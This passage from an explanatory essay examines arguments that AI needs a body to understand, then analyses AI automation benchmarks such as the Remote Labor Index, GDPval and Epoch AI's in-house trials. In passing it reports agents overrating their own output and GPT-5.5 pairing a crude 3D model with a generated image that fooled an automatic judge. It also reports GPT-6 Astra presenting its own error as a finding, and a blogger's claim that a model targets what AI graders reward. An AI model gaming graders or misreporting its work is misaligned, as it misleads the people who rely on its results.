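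Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, give a better reason to doubt that text is enough. A sentence is one interpretation of a scene and leaves most of it out. "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves out that the pork must be cooked and clean, and that the eater must have no allergy or religious objection. "Can I eat this banana?" may be about who owns the banana, whether it is made of wax, or whether the meal has started.

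A single sentence leaves all this out, but people have written at length about allergies, table manners and wax fruit, and a model can combine what they wrote. It cannot learn from text what nobody has written down, such as how hard to twist the lid of a particular jar. The objection is therefore strongest for physical details that people deal with but never describe.

### Whether a learner needs a body

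In his 2002 paper, Dreyfus also argued for the developmental thesis. Any two things are alike and different in indefinitely many ways, so a network that has learned to sort examples correctly may have picked up on a similarity that no person would care about. Nobody will notice until the network meets a case that people would sort differently. People mostly generalise alike, and Dreyfus thought three features of the body explain why. Human brains share an innate structure. Human bodies also affect which things a child meets early and often, beginning with whatever is within reach. And people find the same sorts of outcome satisfying, so they learn to treat situations as similar when the same response works in both.

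As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. To understand the human world, a learner must generalise roughly as people do.
2. Examples alone do not settle which similarities matter.
3. In people, the body settles it.
4. A system without a body has no adequate substitute.
5. Therefore such a system will not come to understand the human world.

Dreyfus described a network with no up or down, no front or back, and no emotional response to success or failure. He thought the odds were "overwhelming" that it would not see the similarities people see.

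The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which looks weaker now than it did in 2002. Language records how people group things. The words "chair", "stool" and "bench" appear in similar sentences because people sit on all three, so a learner can pick up the grouping without ever having sat down. Developers also train models on people's judgements of their answers, which gives the models a rough version of human standards of success. Whether these substitutes are good enough is an empirical question, and studies of the concepts inside models bear directly on it.

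The evidence that bodies matter for learning in animals is real but narrower than its use in AI debates suggests. *Position* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024), which calls for more research on embodied AI, cites an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. One kitten turned a carousel by walking, while a second kitten rode on it. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. However, the other kitten mostly had trouble using sight to guide its own movements, such as putting out a paw as a surface approached. The experiment shows that acting matters for learning to act, but it provides little evidence about whether a learner without a body could come to understand bridges or contracts.

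Paolo and colleagues use "embodied" broadly. They hold that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can truly understand, but they count a network router as embodied because it senses traffic, acts on it and adapts. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models, which learn mostly from fixed data. They expected that personal assistants built on language models might one day count as embodied in a world of symbols. In this broad sense, embodiment means learning from the consequences of one's actions, so a coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and remembers the lesson is already partly embodied. The conclusion that AI needs robots requires a narrower definition.

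#### Robots or software

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought AI researchers should build robots, and in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) he argued for this from evolution. Insects appeared hundreds of millions of years ago, and writing only about 5,000 years ago. Most of evolutionary history therefore went into developing movement and sensing. Brooks inferred that these were the hard part, and that reasoning would be fairly simple once they were in place. In his view, AI researchers had been doing the hard part themselves by giving their programs tidy descriptions of the world.

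Brooks built robots in layers: one avoided obstacles, another wandered and a third explored. Each layer connected sensing to action without consulting a central map, because a robot that can look around can use the world "as its own model", in Brooks's phrase. Many critics took this as a rejection of all representation, but Brooks later objected to that reading, according to *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review with the same title as Brooks's own paper. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, considered the approach promising for intelligent agents, but not for conscious ones, and therefore not for human-like AI.

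The order in which abilities evolved is weak evidence about the order in which engineers must build them. Language models became fluent long before anyone had a robot that could tidy an ordinary kitchen. Brooks was right that movement and perception are hard, but that does not mean every other ability must come after them.

In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni accepts that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denies that this requires robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there are cheaper and need less specialised skill. Today's software agents fit this description rather well. An agent that has deleted a file and then failed to open it has had some contact with what "file" and "delete" refer to, but none with what "heavy" refers to. So if using tools grounds words at all, it grounds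 only a few at a time.

#### Learning a language without the usual body

The sociologist Harry Collins has argued since the 1990s that Dreyfus overlooked society. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins accepts that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members. If people had no hands, English would have no word for "grasp". But he denies that each individual needs such a body to learn the language. He argues that someone who spends enough time talking with experts can learn to speak as they do without being able to do what they do, and he calls this interactional expertise.

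After years among physicists who study gravitational waves, Collins answered technical questions about their field, and most of the physicists who compared his answers with a specialist's could not tell which were his. In related experiments, colour-blind people, who had lived all their lives among people who talk about colour, passed as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch could not pass as people who have it, presumably because they had never spent much time talking about it. These results fit Collins's view that what people can say depends largely on whom they have talked to. A sceptic could object that the colour-blind participants still could not see red, and that a test made entirely of talk failed to detect this.

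The most discussed case is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and had never used her hands, and she learned about the world mainly from people who talked and read to her. Sacks found her intelligent and remarkably well informed. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat used her case against Dreyfus, who replied that she was still embodied in many ways, since she had feelings and a front and a back, and other people moved her about and looked after her.

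This reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis much weaker. If understanding requires so little of a body, most of what Madeleine knew must have come through language, and it is hard to say what a machine with cameras and a vast library would still lack. Feelings are the most likely candidate, but then the argument is about emotion rather than moving and handling things. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016), Collins concludes that language matters at least as much as bodily practice to our conceptual world, and often more.

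In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, however, Collins (2008) predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test unless somebody found a way to embed it in social life. He thought a minimal body would probably be enough. Dreyfus also asked for more than a body. The summary of *Mind Over Machine*, his book with his brother Stuart, describes the requirement as a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours. GPT-4.5, which has no body, passed the 2025 Turing test that Chen and colleagues cite. Collins could object that a short chat is not a well-designed test, but if it is, text can supply much of the social embedding as well.

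#### What the developmental thesis predicts

Unlike the constitutive thesis, the developmental thesis makes a prediction about benchmarks. Systems without bodies should score poorly on physical and causal tasks, especially those that people do without describing what they are doing. It would count against the thesis if such a system did as well as people on physical problems that were new to it and that nobody had written about. High scores in textbook mechanics would not, because a system could learn that material from text.

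Poor scores on physical questions would not be enough to confirm the argument, because a model might fail at a spatial puzzle if it had seen few puzzles of that kind or processed images badly. A fair test would pair physical questions with non-physical ones that are as hard for people and about as rare in written sources. If the model did equally badly on both, its lack of a body would not be the explanation.

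### Whether only the physical world could convince us

The evidential thesis does not depend on any theory of what understanding is. Tan and Jaiswal defend a version of it about AGI, and their argument comes to this:

1. AGI has no agreed test, so the verdict depends on what convinces informed judges.
2. High marks in exams have not convinced them, and written questions about common sense leave out most of what makes real situations difficult.
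3. Lasting success in the physical world would require all the relevant abilities to work together.
4. Therefore only success of that kind would convince them.

Tan and Jaiswal have in mind a robot that copes with live, uncontrolled situations over a long period. They point out that very few people could match GPT-4's score on the American bar exam, while billions find food, drink and shelter every day. Young children know little and make mistakes, yet people credit them with general intelligence because they cope with the world without anyone having to reboot or redesign them.

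Premise 2 is a claim about people's opinions, which can change. When Tan and Jaiswal wrote in 2023, language models often invented facts and did badly on tests of common sense. In 2026 Chen and colleagues said they were convinced, mainly by evidence from conversation, exams and research. They are only four people, but they are informed judges, so it is no longer true that only a robot could convince an informed judge. The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. Success in the physical world would be very convincing, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could be.

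A physical test, such as working in a kitchen, may not settle whether a robot understands. Failure would be hard to interpret, because a robot can drop a plate through weak grippers or a slow camera as easily as through bad judgement. Hawking would have failed such a test in his later years because he was paralysed. Success is better evidence, but it would not satisfy everyone. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it, but he thought we should stop doing so once we learned that it ran on a formal program. A physical test therefore doesn't answer objections to the process behind a machine's answers.

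The case for physical tests is much stronger when the claim is about capability than about understanding. If a company says its system can run a household, written questions about housework are a poor substitute for testing it in real houses for a few months. Searle did not object to AI as a useful tool, and a family that wants help with the laundry does not need to settle whether the robot understands what it is doing.

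Tan and Jaiswal value the real world as a testing ground partly because its situations never repeat, but this also makes systems harder to compare. Robots tested in different homes face different stairs, pets and children, so evaluators would need many homes and long trials to determine whether one robot was better or had been tested in an easier home.

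## What an automation rate counts

Computer work is easier to test than kitchen work because an evaluator can give every system the same files and instructions. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) does this with freelance projects, and clients had already paid professionals to complete most of them. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025, when the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8 per cent. Both figures are shares of the same 240 projects, so their meaning depends on how the researchers chose the projects and what the judges counted as a success.

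### How 550 projects became 240

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started from the freelance marketplace Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that did not suit a repeatable test. It left out physical work (such as local photography), work that involves dealing with the client (such as tutoring), and work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking). It also left out jobs that need a team and products that judges could not open in a web browser. That left 43 categories according to the paper's main text, or 45 according to its appendix.

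The researchers then bought samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers, at an average of $41 each, and collected 550 projects. They discarded those with missing files, incomplete instructions or unsuitable formats, which left 240 projects in 23 categories. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. One project was to make five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, based on a few photographs. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

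Most of these exclusions removed work that is probably hard for AI, but the researchers also dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already complete many of the projects, so including them would have provided little information. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it lowers the automation rate.

### What the judges count as a pass

Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. Each judge reads the client's brief, then looks at the professional's work and then the AI's. The AI passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's version has minor flaws, the judges allow the AI similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

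The rule gives no credit for partial success. A floor plan with one misplaced wall fails just as an empty file does, though a client could fix the plan in a few minutes. In about 400 evaluations from the launch, 46 per cent of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36 per cent were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted or unusable files. Some had more than one of these problems.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judging because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each failed a random 97 per cent of projects without opening the files would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers made two more useful checks. They re-examined every pass, and two of them judged a random sample of 50 projects and found none that the judges had wrongly failed. With a sample that small, the judges could still have wrongly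 failed nearly 6 per cent of the projects, which is more than twice the best score at launch.

### What changed besides the model

Manus, a commercial agent that ran in its own software, achieved the score of 2.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.2 per cent by February 2026. The Center for AI Safety then tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which scored 6.3, 8.3 and 15.8 per cent. It gave these three models a much better set-up than the models tested at launch had.

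| | Launch, October 2025 | Update, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Scale AI's own computer-use software or the open-source OpenHands, for models without their own product | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with a tool for operating graphical programs |
| Time limit | One hour by default | 24 hours |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, and never more than $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
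| Software | Few of the relevant programs installed | More than 30 professional programs |
| Review of the work | Left to the agent | A second agent acts as a demanding client and sends work back |

The last of these additions is a critic loop. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, so it had a separate agent open the files, compare them with the brief and request changes until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. This improved the results, but the Center has not published how much of the rise came from the loop and how much from the larger budgets.

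Some evidence suggests that the set-up affects scores. At launch, GPT-5 passed four projects when it worked through text commands and only two when it had to operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. But more time and software were not enough by themselves for Claude Opus 4.5 to score well. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the model scored only about 4 per cent after the test's creators had extended the time limit and installed more software.

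Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 can be compared more directly, because both ran in Claude Code with the critic loop. Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, but the Center for AI Safety raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text. Most of the difference in projects passed probably comes from the model. It is unknown how much of the whole rise since October 2025 comes from better models, and finding out would require running an old model in the new set-up.

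### Thirty-eight projects

A score of 15.8 per cent means that Fable 5 passed 38 of 240 projects. Manus had passed six. Some sources, such as the newsletter Import AI (2026), give a slightly higher figure of 16.1 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the US government restricted access to the model when the evaluators had results for only 218 projects. The 16.1 per cent is 35 passes out of those 218. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate over all 240 would have been 14.6 per cent.

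Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives no margin of error, but we can calculate a rough one. If the 240 projects were a random sample from a large pool of similar projects, the standard error for the score of 15.8 per cent would be the square root of 0.158 × 0.842 / 240, or about 2.4 percentage points. Two standard errors in each direction give a range of roughly 11 to 20 per cent. The same kind of calculation for Manus gives about 1 to 5 per cent, so chance in the choice of projects cannot explain the rise, though it could easily explain the difference between Opus 4.8, with 20 passes, and GPT-5.5, with 15.

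The leaderboard also says that scores use only the 230 projects kept private to stop developers from training on them. But the published percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230, so they seem to include the ten public ones.

#### Counting dollars or hours instead

The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the professionals had charged for the projects each agent passed. For Manus, the total was $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. This is about half its automation rate, because the projects it passed were cheaper than average. Ranking the agents by dollar value also puts GPT-5, which passed four projects worth $1,180, above Grok 4, which passed five worth $858.

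Expensive projects can dominate a figure weighted by pay. The most expensive project in the index cost $22,500, nearly 16 per cent of the total. An agent that completed only that project would have an automation rate of 0.4 per cent, but its share by pay would be about as high as Fable 5's share by number of projects. If Fable 5's 38 passes were all worth the median of $200, its share by pay would be about 5 per cent.

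Weighting by hours could also change the result, since the longest project took 450 of the roughly 6,000 hours in the index. The change might be small, because the Center for AI Safety found that pass rates did not fall as projects got longer. Counting projects suits a freelancer who wants to know how many of her commissions are at risk, and counting dollars suits a company planning its budget.

#### Why it is not a share of the labour market

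Even with the right weights, 15.8 per cent would not be the share of remote work that AI can do, because the index excludes some kinds of work. Suppose the excluded writing categories make up a fifth of freelance projects and AI would complete half of them successfully. If the rest of the market resembled the index, the overall rate would be about 23 per cent. If the missing fifth were work with clients, and AI would complete none of it successfully, the rate would be about 13 per cent. Nobody knows the true proportions, so 15.8 per cent could be too high or too low.

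Mazeika and colleagues call their projects highly representative of remote knowledge work. They show that the projects take about as long as the jobs in a sample of 275 from Upwork. Their evidence that the projects involve similar kinds of work is weaker, because it counts Upwork's categories rather than the jobs in each one. They acknowledge that the actual jobs lean more towards software. Salaried work differs even more from the projects, since an employee seldom receives a complete brief with all the files attached.

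The freelance market also changes, while the projects in the index stay the same. OpenAI's study with Upwork found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. An agent might eventually complete every project in the index while clients hire people for other kinds of work.

### The automatic judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent that opened both versions of the work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set the agent's threshold so that it passed about 3.3 per cent of the work by four earlier models, the same share the human judges had passed, and then used it on two newer models.

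| Model | Human judges | Automatic judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 × |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 2.9 × |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 2.3 × |

In one example, a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture made separately with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The critic loop may have the same weakness, because its critic is also an AI agent.

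The automatic judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although the comparison included only a few models. It could help a developer check whether a new version is better than the last, but it would be a bad way to decide which work to accept. It passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 15. Even if all 15 were among the 43, about two-thirds of the work it approved would have been unacceptable to a client.

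Adjusting the threshold again would correct the average for these two models, but not necessarily for the next one. The judge's settings suited earlier models, which made obvious mistakes. As AI work starts to look more professional, the remaining faults become harder to see, and the judge becomes less accurate as the scores start to matter.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

GPT-5.5 passed 6.3 per cent of the projects in the RLI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the same model scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval, another benchmark of professional work. Both numbers come from comparing an AI's work with a professional's, but they give very different impressions of how close AI is to doing people's jobs.

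*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 well-paid occupations in which most tasks are digital, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quotation for a customer or a report on an insurance claim. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent.

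APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the recruitment company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. To build it, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had professionals act out 33 client projects for five to ten days each, producing emails, spreadsheets and slides. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent must complete using those files. The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0 per cent.

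| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | 166 files on average, many of them irrelevant |
| Who judges | Three people | Experts in the occupation | An AI model with a checklist |
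| What counts as success | A reasonable client would accept the work | The judge prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | The work meets every item on the list |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Much of the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores probably comes from the kind of work in each benchmark. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, while the RLI mostly requires images, sound and 3D models. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* offers another explanation, that GDPval spells out its tasks in detail while the RLI uses the vaguer briefs of real clients. This may be part of it, but Mazeika and colleagues removed or repaired incomplete briefs, and Brand and Burnham say both benchmarks supply everything the task needs.

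Detailed instructions raise scores on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to less than half their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Employees spend a good part of their time working out this kind of context.

The two pass rules also differ. A GDPval task can count as a loss even when the AI's work is usable. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 29 per cent of the work bad or catastrophic, and in 23 per cent of cases they preferred GPT-5's version. Any two experts agreed only 71 per cent of the time, so individual verdicts on GDPval are fairly noisy.

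#### The cost of checking

A high score saves less time than one might expect, because somebody has to find out which pieces of work are good. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks the AI first, checks the result and does the task herself if it is not good enough:

expected time = AI's time + checking time + (1 − success rate) × expert's time

On these tasks, the expert needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to check the AI's version, which GPT-5 produced in about four. GPT-5 succeeded 39 per cent of the time. If the expert redoes the work whenever it fails, the expected time is 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way made her only 1.12 times as fast. Trying the AI first saves time only if its success rate is above about 28 per cent, so GPT-4o, at 12.5 per cent, would have slowed her down.

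If checking still took 109 minutes, GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9 per cent would make the expert about 2.3 times as fast. The calculation leaves out the consequences of a serious mistake that she misses. It also leaves out the checking that people's work often needs, and this omission makes the AI look worse than it should.

By the same formula, a model with a low automation rate can be useful if its work is quick to check. On an 11.5-hour project, a 15.8 per cent chance of success saves 1.8 hours on average, so trying Fable 5 first is worthwhile if checking takes less than that. The RLI's judges needed about 11 minutes, but they could compare the work with the professional's finished version, which a client would not have.

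#### Several scores from the same answers

Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every APEX-Agents task. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 24.0 per cent of individual attempts. It succeeded at least once on 36.7 per cent of tasks, and all eight times on 13.4 per cent. On average, its work met 39.5 per cent of the checklist items. The 13.4 per cent figure is the most relevant to an employer who cannot check every result. The checklist average is the least like an automation rate, since a contract review that finds three of four problems is not three-quarters finished if the missed one ruins the deal. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports 65 per cent for the best models, which is also a share of the marks on a checklist.

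Low scores on APEX-Agents are partly a result of its design. The professionals could see what GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced and make the tasks harder. The two models that scored highest, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not in that group. This may be a coincidence, but if people revise tasks until certain models fail, those models will probably look worse than they would on ordinary work. Scores also depend on settings, so the APEX-Agents scores in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses more reasoning effort and newer tools.

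The automatic judge worked much better here than in the RLI. It agreed with experts on 98.5 per cent of 747 decisions, probably because most items are factual, such as whether a ratio is correct to two decimal places. But Vidgen and colleagues checked it on the models of the time. The RLI's judge also looked accurate until better models arrived, so evaluators should repeat the check as agents improve.

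#### What a perfect score would mean

Brand and Burnham conclude that the tasks in all three benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. The agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. It never has to ask a client what she meant, respond to comments on a draft or remember a company's policy. APEX-Agents resembles office work somewhat more closely because its agents have to find the relevant files among irrelevant ones, although its creators added this clutter deliberately.

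Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that a list of tasks also leaves out what happens between them, such as building trust with a client. The choice of tasks is debatable too. A summer camp director and a city community centre employee are both recreation workers, but they would describe a typical day quite differently.

Brand and Burnham expect that if AI systems reached very high scores, professionals would spend less time producing documents and more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do. They also expect systems to become more useful in practice as their benchmark scores rise. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about criterion validity, which the benchmarks cannot confirm.

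### Exposure, use and shares of code

Some of the best-known "automation" figures do not come from tests of finished work. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, is the most influential estimate of exposure. It counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it equally well. A contract review that a language model would cut from four hours to two is therefore exposed, even if the model would fail at the review alone. People and GPT-4 judged exposure from task descriptions. The paper estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent at least half.

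Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) uses a different definition of exposure, counting physical tasks that robots can perform today, even if only in limited settings. By this measure, robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, and about 80 per cent of all job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to robots or language models. Yet robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 per cent of tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

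Both enthusiasts and critics mistakenly cite such figures as measures of what AI can reliably do. An enthusiast who turns 80 per cent exposure into "AI can do 80 per cent of jobs" has confused help with replacement. A critic may cite a forecast of small economic effects as evidence that AI cannot do the work, which is a similar mistake. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu used data from Eloundou and colleagues to estimate that about 20 per cent of tasks were exposed. He assumed that companies could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks, and calculated a modest gain in productivity. Because he assumed AI's capability in making this calculation, the result cannot be evidence about it.

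Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite economic studies with modest results in their case against machine intelligence. Studies that measure output or wages after companies adopt AI provide evidence about its economic effects, but a small effect could be due to either slow adoption or weak ability. Studies that start from exposure provide no evidence about either effects or ability. Fable 5's 202 failed projects are a much better argument that AI is unreliable.

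The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with the company's Claude models into "automation", in which the user hands over a task, and "augmentation", in which the user works on it with Claude. In its first report, in February 2025, 43 per cent of conversations counted as automation and 57 per cent as augmentation. The split depends on how people interact with the model, not on how good the result is, so a conversation can count as automation even if the user asks for a report, receives a useless one and gives up. The percentages are also shares of conversations with Claude, so they can change when different customers sign up, even if nobody changes how they work.

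Patwardhan and colleagues call usage figures lagging indicators, because companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. They are right that a test can reveal an ability before anyone uses it. But unlike tests, usage records show which tasks people choose to give to AI.

Companies also announce what share of their code AI writes. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Such a figure depends heavily on how the company counts. In a 2024 account of their coding tools, Google researchers divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the number they accepted or typed themselves, leaving out pasted text.

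The share of code written by AI measures text, but much of a programmer's work is deciding what to build and finding out why it does not work. The share can also rise without AI replacing anything. If a programmer who writes 100 lines a day starts using AI to add 900 lines of tests a day that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90 per cent of her code even though she writes as much as before.

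## Whether high scores carry over to ordinary work

A company choosing between AI systems wants to know whether the one with the higher score will also do better at work that isn't part of any test. This is a question of criterion validity. To answer it, researchers need benchmark scores for several systems and a separate measure of how well the same systems do ordinary work. That measure is hard to get because ordinary work has no answer key, and the people who could judge the results are busy with their own work.

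### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, also tested AI on the work of one of its own researchers. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, from February 2026, Anson Ho picked tasks that came up regularly in the job and gave them to the best AI agents of the time. The agents failed all of them.

Epoch AI later extended the trial to five kinds of work its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues explain that the agents have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Staff mark the results by hand against a rubric that lists what they would expect a colleague's work to get right. The score is the share of rubric items the work meets, and 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to an agent.

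In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent each. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models the following month. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on Epoch AI's index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a good reason to have people do the marking.

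#### Why 65 per cent is still a failed task

An agent that scores 65 per cent has not necessarily done 65 per cent of the job, because the items it meets may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues report that agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

One mistake can also ruin work that is otherwise good. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who acted on that finding would have been worse off than with no report, however well the agent had met the other requirements.

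Even if every item in a task were equally hard and equally important, a model with a high average score would produce few acceptable pieces of work. If a task has ten essential items and a model meets each one 82 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten about 14 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent per item, it will meet all ten about 1 per cent of the time. Real mistakes tend to occur together, which makes complete success more likely than this, but the gap between the average score and the rate of complete success remains large.

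An incomplete piece of work may be a useful draft, but somebody has to find and correct the mistakes, so Epoch AI still has to assign the task to a person. Scores can therefore rise a long way without removing any tasks from anyone's job, and a small further gain can then remove a whole task. Epoch AI has already dropped a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The averages therefore leave out something AI does well, and slightly understate how much of Epoch AI's work AI can do.

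#### What the trial says about the index

Across 2026, scores on the index and performance on tasks at Epoch AI rose together. Agents failed every task in February, but by autumn they met most of the rubric and had mastered one task. Among the leading models in November, however, index scores barely predicted a 17-point gap in performance on these tasks.

These results are compatible. An index score can be good evidence that this year's model will do better work than last year's, but poor evidence about which of this month's leading models to buy, which is the choice most buyers face. Similarly, height is a good guide to who will play basketball well in a school, but a poor one among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

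The gap comes from comparing two models at one small employer, and the same models rank in the opposite order on other tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra also passed more than twice as many legal assignments in another test. OpenAI chose which results to announce, but a law firm might still have good reason to prefer the model that did worse at Epoch AI.

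In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests why GPT-6.2 Astra might do better on tests than in office work. He says it can solve very hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wanted, and that it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, its scores will be too high on tests graded by AI models, and grading by hand will reveal the difference. But he relies mainly on users' impressions, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

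Informal trials can also favour the models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on the blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. There seemed to be no public instructions for this, so the model read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate it, and wrote six games that worked first time. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. Neither task resembles a standard benchmark, so the model's abilities extend beyond the tests. But Mollick had no rubric and no person doing the same tasks for comparison, and the business plan, though impressive, doesn't show that the business would attract customers.

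### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI has much more evidence, because its researchers give work to AI agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete this work on their own. The rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

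The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian news site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
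| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Benchmarks have tested coding most heavily, so the low figure for inference code is surprising. It may be low because inference code has to fit a large private system and run fast on expensive hardware, whereas a typical benchmark problem requires a small fix that passes some tests.

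#### Researchers choose what to delegate

The 46 per cent is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, and researchers presumably keep the work they expect an agent to get wrong. If they delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would be completing 23 per cent of all such tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

A change in the mix of tasks could raise the overall success rate substantially. If half the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the rates in the table would give an overall success rate of 52 per cent. If monitoring grew to three-quarters, the rate would rise to about 66 per cent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, describes a shift of this kind. Every type of agent use grew between January and August,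 but technical help and monitoring, which have the highest success rates, were among those that grew notably.

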